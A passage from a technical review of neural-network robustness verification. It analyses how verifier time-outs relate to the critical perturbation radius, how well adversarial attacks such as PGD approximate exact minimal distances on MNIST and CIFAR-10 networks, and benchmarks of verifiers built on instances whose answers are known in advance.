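Bosman and colleagues also tested larger and adversarially trained networks, where unresolved queries were far more common. They attribute this to the complexity of queries near the radius where the result changes from safe to violated. They may be right, but their method would leave the unresolved queries near that radius even if queries at every radius were equally hard.

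A counterexample at radius 0.08 resolves an earlier time-out at 0.30, and a proof at a larger radius resolves an earlier time-out at a smaller one. The only time-outs that can remain unresolved at the end of the search lie, like r*, between the largest proven radius and the smallest radius with a counterexample.

Bisection also places most of its queries close to r*. In a range 0.4 wide, the first query can be as much as 0.2 from r*, but the fifth is within 0.0125 and the eighth within about 0.0016. Because bisection samples the region near r* so densely, it will record many failures there.

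The width of the gap is better evidence than its position. If only the radii very close to r* were hard, the gap would be narrow compared with r*. The table gives test-set averages for some of the networks. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic-sign photographs, and PGD training means training on examples made by the PGD attack.

| Network | Training | Average proven radius | Average gap | Pairs with a failure in the gap |
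|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | ordinary | 0.073 | 0.003 | 19% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | ordinary | 0.138 | 0.012 | 76% |
| MNIST, medium convolutional | PGD at 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.053 | 99% |
| GTSRB, 7 layers | ordinary | 0.007 | 0.010 | 63% |
| GTSRB, 7 layers | PGD at 8/255 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 85% |

In the first row, the gap is about 4% of the proven radius and barely wider than the grid step of 0.002, which is consistent with a narrow band of difficulty. In the last row, the verifier proved an average radius of 0.015, but the smallest radius with a counterexample averaged about 0.044, nearly three times as large. If r* is typically close to 0.015, the verifier was failing on violated instances far above r*, and if r* is close to 0.044, it was already failing at about a third of r*. Many narrow gaps and a few huge ones could produce the same average, but the average does not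 suggest that the difficulty is confined to a narrow band.

The GTSRB runs used α,β-CROWN on graphics processors, with an hour per query. This verifier won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2024. A weak verifier is therefore not the obvious explanation.

### Time-outs, memory and training

On CIFAR-10, the verifier could not settle any query, at any radius, for 19% to 62% of the test images, depending on the network and its training. Runtime had little to do with most of these failures. In each of the eight CIFAR-10 experiments, errors, which include running out of memory, outnumbered time-outs by about 30 to 1 or more, and the average query lasted two minutes or less. The convolutional GTSRB networks had no time-outs, although at least 85% of their test images ended with a failed query inside the gap. A network that does not fit in a graphics processor's 11 gigabytes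 of memory will fail at any radius, so these experiments cannot be used to locate a peak in runtime.

For the fully connected GTSRB networks, by contrast, every failure was a time-out. The seven-layer network trained with examples from FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, used 907 hours in total, nearly all of it on 900 queries that timed out. The roughly 740 queries that finished took about half a minute each on average. Queries tended either to finish quickly or to reach the one-hour limit. Exponential growth in the number of cases with ε would produce this split, but the split would look the same whether the sharp rise came at half of r* or at 99% of it.

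Adversarial training changes both r* and the time needed to find it. For the smallest-radius MNIST network, called nn, it had these effects:

| Training of nn | Average proven radius | Time-outs |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.031 | 3 |
| FGSM | 0.174 | 209 |
| PGD | 0.268 | 178 |

Each of these searches converged on its own r*, so most queries in all three rows were close to the boundary. Time-outs still increased about sixtyfold. One plausible reason is that the verifier has to work with a much larger ball when the boundary is at 0.174 than when it is at 0.031, and bounds are looser over a larger ball. The radius cannot be the whole explanation, because PGD training gave the larger average radius but slightly fewer time-outs.

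The small convolutional MNIST network separates the influences better. Three versions of it had similar average proven radii: 0.138 with ordinary training, 0.149 with a method called DiffAI, and 0.159 with a form of PGD training. The searches took 537, 160 and 1,957 hours respectively. DiffAI includes an over-approximation of the network's behaviour in the training loss, which favours weights that are easy to bound. Its searches took about a twelfth as long as those for PGD training, at almost the same radius. A smaller relaxation error can explain a difference that large, but the size of the ball and its closeness to r* cannot.

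### Work carried over from one radius to another

Most verifiers start each query from scratch, even though queries at neighbouring radii are almost the same problem. Two studies from 2026 measured how much time verifiers could save by reusing work from earlier queries. Both ran verifiers at many radii per image, so they also provide evidence about which radii are hard for verifiers.

Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, used ten MNIST test images and three of the twelve networks from the earlier study. They first tested 20 radii per image, starting at 0.001 and spaced 0.02 apart. They then searched the region between robust and violated answers in steps of 0.002, going up from the largest radius proved robust and down from the smallest radius at which a violation was found. They continued in each direction until a query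 timed out. The time limit was again one hour per query.

| Network | Robust | Violated | Timed out | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | 104 | 10 | 144 | 2 |
| mnist-net_256x2 | 118 | 26 | 138 | 1 |
| mnist-net_256x4 | 63 | 0 | 192 | 0 |

The solver timed out on 474 of the 798 instances. The paper reports that time-outs were especially frequent where answers change from robust to violated, but its counts suggest they were common over a much wider range of radii. If each fine search stopped at its first time-out, the fine searches could have produced at most 60 time-outs across the ten images and three networks. At least 414 must then have come from the coarse grid, or about 14 of the 20 radii for each image on each network. In the earlier study, the average proven radius on test images was between 0.034 and 0.067 for these networks, so only about four of the 20 coarse radii would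 normally lie below r*. Most of the time-outs were therefore probably on violated instances, many at radii several times r*.

The researchers report that most of the instances they expected to be violated timed out. The expected fall in runtime above r* therefore largely failed to appear with SYMPHONY, a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer problems. SYMPHONY does not use adversarial attacks, which other verifiers run to find counterexamples quickly. The researchers warn that nobody has compared SYMPHONY with the best solvers on neural networks and that its runtimes should not be considered state of the art.

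Their warm-starting method reuses the search tree and cutting planes from a solved instance. Cutting planes are extra linear conditions that tighten the relaxation without excluding any real solution. In their formulation, a new ε changes only the limits on the pixels, so the solver can recalculate the old bound of each case for the new limits instead of rebuilding the tree.

When the solver had proved one radius and went on to a larger one that was also robust, the average time fell from 538 to 16 seconds on mnist-net, from 730 to 83 on mnist-net_256x2, and from 503 to 21 on mnist-net_256x4. Much of the work in proving the larger radius must therefore repeat the proof of the smaller one. These averages include only instances that the solver could also settle from scratch within an hour, so they are weak evidence about the hardest radii. When the solver moved between two violated radii, the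 average rose from 142 to 731 seconds, and 116 of 120 runs became slower.

Warm-starting from another radius also settled 191 instances that had previously timed out. The results table gives a success rate of 100% for this group, which seems too high given that the baseline had 474 time-outs. The table may leave out failed attempts. The paper's conclusion gives a total of 300 previously timed-out instances settled across all forms of warm-starting, but its table adds up to 255. The paper also does not report which of the 191 instances proved to be robust, so the savings on them cannot be placed above or below r*.

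*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) carries information in the other direction, from larger radii to smaller ones. Suppose the verifier has ruled out every counterexample at ε = 0.03 with neuron 5 on and neuron 9 off. This combination is called a conflict. It still holds at ε = 0.02, so the verifier can skip that branch there. The verifier cannot reuse the conflict at ε = 0.04, because the additional points might include a counterexample with those settings.

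They added this to the verifier Marabou and searched for r* to a precision of 0.001 on 1,000 MNIST test images. Reusing conflicts reduced the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of completed searches from 160 to 185, leaving 815 unfinished. They reported only the total time for each search, not the time at each radius, so the unfinished searches could have stalled just below r* or much earlier.

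All three studies used the network mnist-net_256x2, which allows a rough comparison. In the 2025 study it was the fastest of the twelve networks, at about two and a half minutes per query. On the same network, SYMPHONY timed out on almost half of the instances, and Marabou without reuse completed 16% of the searches. The machines, time limits and choice of radii differed, so these results do not rank the verifiers. They do mean that difficulty depends on both the instance and the verifier, so r*, a property of the network and the image, cannot alone determine where the hard region begins.

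### A large radius and a radius close to r*

Many papers report the average runtime or success rate at a few fixed values of ε. A rise and then a fall in this average does not by itself show that instances are hardest near r*, because each ε is close to r* for some images and far from it for others. At ε = 0.04, the four-layer MNIST network in the study by Bosman and colleagues was robust on 66% of the training images that it classified correctly, and another of the study's twelve networks was robust on 49%. An average at that radius therefore combines proofs far below r*, proofs just below it, and searches for counterexamples above it.

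An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Three images have r* equal to 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09, and any violated instance takes one second. Under the first rule, the time for a proof depends only on the radius, starting at one second at ε = 0 and doubling with every further 0.01. Under the second, it depends only on how close ε is to r*, and a proof takes 1/(1 − ε/r*)² seconds. The average times across the three images are as follows.

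| ε | Only the radius matters | Only closeness matters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.0 s | 4.3 s |
| 0.05 | 21.7 s | 14.0 s |
| 0.08 | 86.0 s | 27.7 s |
| 0.10 | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |

Both columns rise and then fall sharply. The fall at 0.10 comes from the lack of robust images at that radius and doesn't explain why the earlier proofs were slow. The two rules are easy to distinguish when we compare the images at the same fraction of r*. At five-sixths of r*, the closeness rule gives 36 seconds for every image, while the radius rule gives about 6, 32 and 181 seconds, depending on the image.

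Average runtime can follow the same curve without any branching, even if no individual verifier slows down near r*. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) runs incomplete verifiers in order from fastest to slowest. A fast method based on linear programming tries each image first, and a slower one based on semidefinite programming, a tighter type of relaxation, tries only the images the first could not certify. At a very small ε, the fast method should certify nearly everything. As ε grows, more images need the slower method and the average time rises. If an attack is run beforehand and the images it succeeds on are removed, few images remain at a large ε, and the average time per original image falls again.

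The cascade also shows that a verifier's failure at one ε may reveal little about r*. In an MNIST example, the linear method certified 14% of the images, the semidefinite method 22%, and the cascade 36%, in less than half the time of the semidefinite method alone. Since 14 and 22 add up to 36, the tighter method apparently failed on every image that the looser one certified at the same ε. Maleki and Adibi explain that the semidefinite solver often fails to converge. They add that a verifier may do badly on a network trained with a different kind of bound.

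The effect of the radius alone is clearest in the ℓ0 norm, where ε is the number of pixels that an attacker may change. Deng, He and colleagues (2026) note in *FOCUSBRANCH* that a 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. That is 156 times the number of sets of four pixels, regardless of how many pixels must change to reach the nearest adversarial example.

Their verifier, FocusBranch, checks these sets in groups, each described by a set of pixels S and a level l. If ε is 5 and l is 2, the group allows up to three altered pixels outside S. One successful bound verifies every set in the group. If the bound is too loose, FocusBranch divides the group into smaller ones. Before starting, it tests a sample of groups to estimate which starting level will be fastest.

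At ε = 5, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate instances on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5% for the strongest earlier method. On convolutional networks the figures were 85.9% and 61.4%. An image's r* does not depend on which program is used, so many of the instances that the earlier method could not verify at five pixels were hard because of how it divided up the problem. Any decline in success as ε increases from, say, three to six pixels would also be difficult to interpret, because the number of pixel sets grows very quickly over that range while ε also gets closer to some images' r*.

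For the ℓ∞ norm, the twelve MNIST networks of Bosman and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the radius itself affects runtime, apart from its closeness to r*. Networks with a larger average proven radius tend to take longer per query, with a rank correlation of about 0.94 calculated from the published tables. At the low end, mnist-net_256x2 has a radius of 0.037 and takes 0.04 hours per query. Near the high end, the four-layer network has a radius of 0.073 and takes 0.41 hours. All the searches closed in on r*, so closeness alone would not obviously explain why the times follow the radius. The evidence is weak, though, because there are only twelve networks and depth may explain part of the pattern. The five networks with the smallest radii are also the five fastest, and all have three layers.

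To separate the effect of the ball's size from the effect of closeness to r*, a study would need to record each query's runtime and ε, along with the r* of its image. Plotting runtime against ε/r* puts every boundary at 1, so a peak there can't come from mixing images with different thresholds. Because ε and ε/r* rise together for any single image, the study would also have to compare images at the same ratio but different radii, for instance at 90% of r* when r* is 0.03 and when it is 0.15. If the second group takes much longer, the size of the ball matters in addition to closeness. To test the effect of closeness, the study would hold ε at 0.05 and compare images with r* just above 0.05 with images with r* near 0.15.

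The 2025 study, the warm-starting study and the study by Elsaleh and colleagues do not plot runtime against ε/r*. Data from the first two are public and may be enough for a first attempt at such a plot, although bisection leaves few measurements far from r*. Further runs at fixed multiples of r*, such as 0.25, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 2, would fill in the rest of the curve.

The hardest images are difficult to place on such a plot, because r* is unknown for an image with a wide verification gap. Leaving them out would remove the cases of most interest. One could instead give each query a range of possible ratios. If r* lies between 0.02 and 0.05, a query at radius 0.03 has a ratio between 0.6 and 1.5, so a query that times out there could be above or below r*. A time-out also gives only a minimum runtime. Counting it as exactly one hour would flatten the top of the curve, so medians are safer than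 means as long as fewer than half the queries at a given ratio time out.

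## How close attacks come to the exact radius

Measuring how far an attack overshoots r* requires computing r* exactly, which means running a complete verifier until it finishes. Researchers have done this for small networks since 2017. On average, good attacks came within about 13% of the exact distance, and a pool of attacks came within a few per cent. Errors on individual images were sometimes several times larger, and the averages exclude images on which the solver never finished.

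### Ninety targets and one attack

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, tested a minimum-norm attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had published that year. It aims for a chosen wrong class t by minimising

d(x, x′) + c · g(x′), where g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), 0 )

Here d is the distance from the original picture, Zᵢ is the network's score for class i, and c sets how much weight the attack gives to changing the label. The term g falls to zero when the score for class t is at least as high as every other class's score, and then only the distance matters.

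The network was an MNIST classifier with 24 hidden neurons per layer and 97% accuracy. The attack produced a counterexample for each of the nine wrong classes on each of ten test images. The researchers then used Reluplex to run a bisection search between zero and the attack's distance, stopping when the bounds were within 0.001 of each other. Of the 90 searches in the ℓ∞ norm, 38 finished. In those, the exact distance was on average 11.6% shorter than the attack's, so the attack's distance was about 13% longer than the minimum.

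Each of these distances is to a particular wrong class, whereas r* is the shortest of the nine. An attack that greatly overestimates the distance to a far class can still estimate r* well, as long as it is accurate for the nearest class.

Individual errors were much larger than the average. In many cases the nearest counterexample was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. Carlini and colleagues traced this to gradient descent settling in a local minimum. When they first moved the picture slightly towards the nearest counterexample, the attack found it. Small random moves did not help much, and the right direction was known only from the verifier's result.

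When the attack did badly on a picture for one target class, it often did badly for that picture's other target classes too. For one picture of a 9, on a version of the network trained with adversarial examples, the exact distances were 21% to 47% shorter than the attack's. Averaging over many target classes therefore hides some pictures on which the attack is unreliable across target classes.

Exact distances also let the researchers check whether adversarial training had made the network more robust or only harder to attack. On the 35 targets for which both searches finished, training raised the mean exact distance to the nearest counterexample from 0.039 to 0.165. The attack overestimated this distance by about the same percentage on both networks, so training had not simply made the attack less accurate. For seven of the 35 targets, however, the nearest counterexample was closer after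 training.

### Counterexamples that PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues tested whether any perturbation within a fixed radius could make a network misclassify a picture. Because this required only a yes-or-no answer, they could cover all 10,000 pictures in the MNIST test set. For one convolutional network at ε = 0.1, their mixed-integer solver determined the answer for every picture. It found that 4.38% could be misclassified, including those the network got wrong without any perturbation, while PGD had found only 4.11%.

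The difference of 0.27 percentage points amounts to 27 pictures, and it is small partly because most test pictures had no counterexample within 0.1. Apart from the 189 pictures that the network misclassified without any attack, 249 had such a counterexample. PGD missed 27 of those 249, or 11%. The same calculation is possible for the other MNIST networks on which the solver reached a definite answer for every picture.

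| Network | ε | Correct at first but violated | Missed by PGD | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, trained for 0.1 | 0.1 | 249 | 27 | 11% |
| Fully connected, PGD-trained | 0.1 | 572 | 71 | 12% |
| Convolutional, trained for 0.2 | 0.2 | 645 | 114 | 18% |
| Convolutional, trained for 0.3 | 0.3 | 1,439 | 309 | 21% |
| Convolutional, trained for 0.4 | 0.4 | 2,285 | 976 | 43% |

The misses rise steeply with ε, but the radius may not be the only cause, because each convolutional row is a separately trained network. Tjeng and colleagues grouped the violated pictures by exact r* in bins of width 0.01. They found that a single random start of PGD nearly always succeeded when r* was small, but success fell sharply as r* approached ε. For pictures with the same r*, PGD did worse on the networks trained for larger perturbations.

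They attribute the first pattern to where PGD starts. PGD succeeds only if it starts at a point from which the gradient leads to a counterexample, and such points should fill more of the ball when r* is far below ε. They point out that, if this explanation is right, a network trained so that its nearest counterexamples lie just inside ε would look robust to PGD without being robust.

A complete method can find fewer counterexamples than an attack if its solver is slow. On the convolutional network at ε = 0.1, the commercial solver Gurobi decided every picture. On the same problems, the free solver GLPK found counterexamples for only 3.50% of the pictures, fewer than PGD, and left another 3.80% undecided.

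### Seven attacks against an exact solver

Marro and Lombardi made the largest of these comparisons. For each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained three small network designs in three ways: with ordinary training, with PGD training, and with PGD training plus a penalty and pruning step that keep more ReLUs stable. The networks had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. The comparison covered 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images, each tested on all nine networks for its data set.

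The researchers ran seven attacks on each picture and kept the shortest distance. They gave this distance to MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' solver, to guide how far it searched. The solver first had 120 seconds to find any counterexample. If it found one but didn't prove it was the nearest, a main run of up to two hours followed. The whole process took about 45,000 core-hours. Each distance is measured to the nearest point where the network's answer changes, even if the original answer was wrong. This matters for CIFAR-10 networks that were right only 32% to 56% of the time.

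The slower pool of attacks gave a mean distance 4.09% above the exact mean on MNIST and 2.21% above it on CIFAR-10. For a faster version of the pool, the figures were 4.65% and 2.04%, so more computation brought little improvement on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10. These figures are averages over nine networks, and the results vary considerably between networks. The table gives the slower pool's overestimate and, in brackets, the share of exact searches that finished.

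| Network | Ordinary training | PGD training | PGD training with stable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1.5% (95.4%) | 2.5% (99.6%) | 2.1% (82.5%) |
| MNIST B | 3.4% (74.6%) | 4.3% (85.7%) | 4.8% (75.6%) |
| MNIST C | 4.5% (86.2%) | 8.8% (97.3%) | 4.8% (95.6%) |
| CIFAR-10 A | 1.6% (81.2%) | 4.4% (82.5%) | 0.3% (92.7%) |
| CIFAR-10 B | 1.4% (56.3%) | 3.2% (58.9%) | 1.4% (81.7%) |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2.1% (100%) | 3.1% (100%) | 2.4% (100%) |

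PGD training increased the overestimate for all six designs, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. Carlini and colleagues saw no such increase, but they had only 35 targets and one pair of networks. If the larger study is right, attacks estimate the radius less accurately on networks trained to resist them.

The low averages depend on using several attacks together, as no attack did nearly as well alone. In the next table, BIM is the basic iterative method, essentially PGD without the random start. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to where the label would change. The Brendel and Bethge attack starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. The last two columns give the pool's overestimate with one attack removed. The full pool's overestimates are 4.09% and 2.21%.

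| Attack | Alone, MNIST | Alone, CIFAR-10 | Pool without it, MNIST | Pool without it, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| BIM | 10.9% | 20.0% | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Brendel and Bethge | 18.5% | 509% | 6.8% | 2.5% |
| FGSM | 44.4% | 31.8% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Random noise | 414% | 1,207% | 4.1% | 2.2% |

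DeepFool was the best single attack on CIFAR-10 and one of the weaker ones on MNIST. The Brendel and Bethge attack was unremarkable alone on MNIST, yet removing it from the pool worsened the results more than removing any other attack, presumably because it searches from the other side of the boundary and so its errors differ from theirs. On CIFAR-10, using this attack alone would have overestimated r* by 509% with the slower settings and by 51% with the faster ones, which used steps a hundred times larger.

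Marro and Lombardi care more about predictability than accuracy. An attack that always overshot by exactly 10% would be as useful as an exact solver, since one could divide its answer by 1.1. They fitted a straight line between the attack distances and the exact ones and computed R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. For the slower pool, R² averaged 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10. R² can be high even when the distances are inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, random noise gave distances 13 times the exact ones but still reached 0.910.

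The counterexamples from all seven attacks and from MIPVerify are available as a data set called UG100. Researchers can run a new attack on these networks and see how far its results are from the optimum without repeating the exact searches.

### What a 3% overestimate is worth

Suppose a picture's exact radius r* is 0.100 and the nearest counterexample the attack finds is at distance 0.103. The attack misses existing counterexamples only when the radius being tested is between 0.100 and 0.103. If the attack overestimated r* by 3% for every picture, then at ε = 0.1 it would miss counterexamples only for pictures with r* between about 0.097 and 0.1.

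The number of pictures an attack misses depends on how many have thresholds just below ε. In the convolutional network that Tjeng and colleagues verified at ε = 0.1, 249 correctly classified pictures had thresholds up to 0.1. If these thresholds were evenly spread, an attack that overestimated them by 3% would have missed about seven pictures. PGD missed 27, which would correspond to an overestimate of about 12%. This is close to the 11% that Marro and Lombardi measured for PGD alone on MNIST, but the agreement may be partly luck, because training a network to resist perturbations of 0.1 could easily push thresholds towards 0.1. The same calculation gives an overestimate of 75% for the network trained and tested at 0.4, so PGD's accuracy in one setting does not reliably predict its accuracy in another.

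The attack still certifies no radius, however small its average error, because the error on a single picture can be much larger. An average error of 3% can result from a 60% error on one picture in twenty and no error on the rest. For the pictures where the exact distance is 40% shorter than the attack distance, an attack distance of 0.103 means that r* is only 0.062.

Marro and Lombardi tried to use the attack distance to estimate the exact distance cautiously. They fitted a line so that only 1% of exact distances would fall below it, then tested it on held-out pictures. With the slower pool, about 1% fell below the line for every network. With the faster pool, the share was about 4% for one CIFAR-10 network. The estimate is statistical and applies to pictures like those in the sample. Fitting the line requires exact distances, and the method cannot identify which pictures will fall below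 it.

Small errors matter less for a whole data set. Bosman and colleagues describe a network by its robustness distribution, which is the distribution of critical ε values over a set of inputs. Their four-layer MNIST network has an average proven radius of 0.073, so a 3% overestimate is about 0.002, the same as the step between their candidate radii. If a pool of attacks were that accurate on their networks, replacing the verifier's counterexample radii with attack distances would hardly change the distribution.

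The measurements also suggest that a verifier that runs attacks first spends most of its time on instances where ε is below r* or just above it. The faster pool took about eight hours on one desktop computer for all 18 networks, or less than a second per picture. On networks like these, an attack should therefore settle most violated instances quickly once ε is 5% or 10% above r*. A pool of this quality would probably have settled most of the violated instances on which SYMPHONY timed out.

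Salman and colleagues found that PGD's nearest counterexamples were 1.5 to 5 times as far away as the radii that the best single-neuron relaxation could prove. If PGD overshot by 20%, the true distances would still be 1.25 to about 4.2 times the proven radii. Attack error alone would explain even the smallest gap only if PGD overshot by 50%, which happens on some pictures but is far above the averages in the exact comparisons. Most of the gap is therefore more likely to come from the relaxation proving radii below r* than from PGD overshooting r*.

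### Pictures without an exact answer

All of these figures come from cases where an exact solver finished, and those cases are not a random sample. The results of Carlini and colleagues show how different the unfinished cases can be. Their paper reports the attack's mean distance for the finished searches and for all 90, and the mean for the unfinished ones can be calculated from these.

| Network and norm | Searches finished | Mean attack distance, finished | Mean attack distance, unfinished |
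|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.078 |
| PGD-trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 8.0 |
| PGD-trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 12.5 |

In every row, the attack's counterexamples were much farther away in the searches that Reluplex could not finish than in those it finished. Either the nearest counterexamples for those targets were distant, or the attack missed closer ones. The published averages don't show which explanation is right, and either would make a search slower.

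Including the unfinished searches can make the attack look better than it was. On the ordinary network in the ℓ∞ norm, Reluplex improved on the attack by an average of 11.6% in the searches it finished, but by 6.0% over all 90 searches. The average for the unfinished searches alone is about 2%. In those searches, Reluplex ran out of time before it could find closer counterexamples or rule them out, so the 2% measures the verifier's progress rather than the attack's accuracy.

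Marro and Lombardi excluded the images for which MIPVerify did not prove an optimum, on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 B network they excluded 44%, so the average overestimate of 1.4% covers only the other 56%. If the attacks had overestimated the radius by 20% on the excluded images, the average for that network would be about 9.5%.

Using the attacks to guide the solver may have added to the problem. A bad overestimate gave MIPVerify a larger ball to search, with more unstable neurons and a greater chance of a time-out, so the pictures with the worst attack errors may be the ones most likely to have dropped out. The attacks did not bias any finished answer, because MIPVerify still had to rule out every closer counterexample.

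MIPVerify finished every search on the CIFAR-10 C networks, and the overestimates there, 2.1% to 3.1%, are in the same range as the others. Across the nine networks for each data set, the share of finished searches has almost no relation to the size of the overestimate (the rank correlation is below 0.2 for both). These results are some evidence that excluding unfinished searches does not hide large errors, although the CIFAR-10 C networks have only 1,922 parameters and are right less than half the time.

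The fixed-radius results of Tjeng and colleagues suggest the opposite for at least one network. On a fully connected MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, tested at ε = 0.1, the solver timed out on 16% of the pictures. Among the pictures it settled, 1,018 were classified correctly but had an adversarial example within that radius, and PGD missed 285 of these (28%). A separate incomplete verifier proved 372 of the undecided pictures robust. If all the other undecided pictures had adversarial examples, PGD would have missed 68%. On the two networks for which the solver settled every picture at the same radius, PGD missed 11% to 12%.

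On another network, the solver could not settle every image. PGD missed only 3% of the known violated images, so a network that is hard to verify is not always hard to attack. But because some images remain unsettled, the true share it missed could be as high as 50%.

The studies by Tjeng and colleagues and by Marro and Lombardi had to use networks that an exact solver could handle, which ruled out typical image classifiers. Tjeng and colleagues settled every picture only for convolutional networks that had been trained to make a relaxation's bounds tight. Verifying a network of the same design trained with PGD took 39 times as long per picture at ε = 0.1 and left 3% of the pictures undecided. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for designs and training settings that gave a reasonable compromise between accuracy and solver convergence.

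Exact verification can work on a large network. The largest network in the study by Tjeng and colleagues had 107,496 ReLUs, and at ε = 8/255 the solver left only 0.31% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures undecided. PGD had failed on between 18% and 23% of the pictures that had an adversarial example within that radius. But the network had been trained for tight bounds, and it misclassified 73% of the unperturbed test pictures.

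Adversarial training affects which searches finish, and nobody has fully explained why. Reluplex finished 81 of 90 searches on the PGD-trained network and 38 on the ordinary one, although counterexamples for the former were about four times as far away. Carlini and colleagues suspected that the PGD-trained network made less use of its ReLUs' non-linearity, but when they counted how many ReLUs switched state between each picture and its counterexample, they found no significant difference. On all six of Marro and Lombardi's network designs, MIPVerify also finished at least as many searches after PGD training as before it. On Bosman and colleagues' smallest-radius MNIST network, however, PGD training greatly increased the number of time-outs. Exact comparisons can therefore over-represent or under-represent PGD-trained networks, depending on the solver.

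## Tests on instances whose answer is known in advance

Exact comparisons cover only the pictures for which a solver finishes, and ordinary benchmarks can also leave instances unresolved. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) ran five verifiers on a standard set of 90 robustness questions about fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of six minutes each. The most successful verifier settled 47. When every verifier times out on an instance and no attack succeeds, ε could be above or below r*.

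A proof that only one verifier reports is also hard to check. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of vision transformer problems from the 2023 verification competition (vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches). No participant found a counterexample to any of them, and the verifier Marabou reported proofs for them all. Those proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

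Researchers can avoid both difficulties by choosing the answer first. They either build a network that a short argument shows to be robust, or plant a counterexample in a network that is not robust.

### Networks that are robust by design

Troxell and colleagues took the first route with VeriStress-GT, a program that generates robust instances in nine ways. They produced 225 instances and ran α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and nnenum on them, with a general limit of 600 seconds per instance.

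One of the nine constructions computes r* and then sets ε below it. For each wrong class k, a mixed-integer program with the same on/off switches as Tjeng and colleagues' finds tₖ, the size of the smallest perturbation at which class k scores at least as high as the correct class. The smallest tₖ is r*. The networks have 50 inputs, five classes and two hidden layers of 5 to 100 neurons each. ε is 0.5, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 or 0.9999 times r*.

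Other constructions need no solver to establish the answer. In one of them, neurons come in pairs with the incoming values

z₁ = γ + w·(x − x₀) and z₂ = γ − w·(x − x₀)

where γ is a positive constant. The two values always add up to 2γ, so the larger is at least γ. The network's margin is the larger value of the pair in which that value is lowest, and so it never falls below γ for any input. If γ is 0.1 and w·(x − x₀) can vary between −1 and 1, each value ranges from −0.9 to 1.1 and both neurons are unstable. A relaxation that treats them separately allows both outputs to be zero at once, which the real network never does.

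A convolutional version uses two copies of one filter, adding a constant b to the output of one and a smaller constant c to the output of the other. Because ReLU never decreases as its input grows, ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) cannot be negative for any filter output s. The margin is a positive constant plus an average of these differences, so it is always positive.

Networks of these two types have no misclassified points, so r* is infinite and no ε is close to it. The verifiers still failed on many of them.

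| Verifier | Failures on paired neurons (of 14) | Failures on paired filters (of 46) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 10 |
| Marabou | 12 | 12 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 11 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 10 |
| nnenum | not supported | 15 |

At most eight of these 79 failures were wrong answers, since the verifiers gave only eight wrong answers on the whole suite. The rest were time-outs, "unknown" answers or program errors. Distance to the boundary cannot explain the time-outs, but a small margin might. A margin can be tiny everywhere without reaching zero, and the guaranteed margin was as low as 0.00001 for some paired neurons and 0.001 for some paired filters. The published scores do not show whether the failures occurred mainly on the instances with these small margins.

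Network size alone did not make the verifiers fail. In 50 convolutional networks, each layer in a stack of up to ten shrinks the differences between inputs, and all five verifiers proved all 50. In another five networks, the first layers map the whole ball to a single point, so the outputs of all later layers are constant over the ball. The four verifiers that could process these networks took less than six seconds on average, even with up to 50 later layers.

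### Scores below a known radius

On the 31 instances with a computed r*, the verifiers scored as follows. The last two columns cover the whole suite.

| Verifier | Proved (of 31) | Mean time | Wrong answers (of 225) | Time-outs and unknowns (of 225) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 19 | 242 s | 0 | 32 |
| Marabou | 19 | 229 s | 5 | 41 |
| NeuralSAT | 27 | 127 s | 2 | 23 |
| PyRAT | 19 | 99 s | 0 | 25 |
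| nnenum | 24 | 136 s | 1 | 45 |

α,β-CROWN and PyRAT never gave a wrong answer. Each of α,β-CROWN's twelve failures here was a time-out or an "unknown", while some of PyRAT's twelve may have been program errors. Troxell and colleagues do not break the wrong answers down by construction, but the totals limit them. At least seven of Marabou's twelve failures, two of NeuralSAT's four and six of nnenum's seven were not wrong answers.

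The mean times show that α,β-CROWN and PyRAT failed in different ways. Twelve 600-second runs alone would bring the average over 31 instances to 232 seconds. α,β-CROWN's average is just above that, which fits twelve full time-outs and about 17 seconds for each proof. PyRAT's average of 99 seconds allows at most five full time-outs, so it must have stopped early, with "unknown" or an error, on most of its failures. A longer time limit might have helped α,β-CROWN but would have made little difference to PyRAT.

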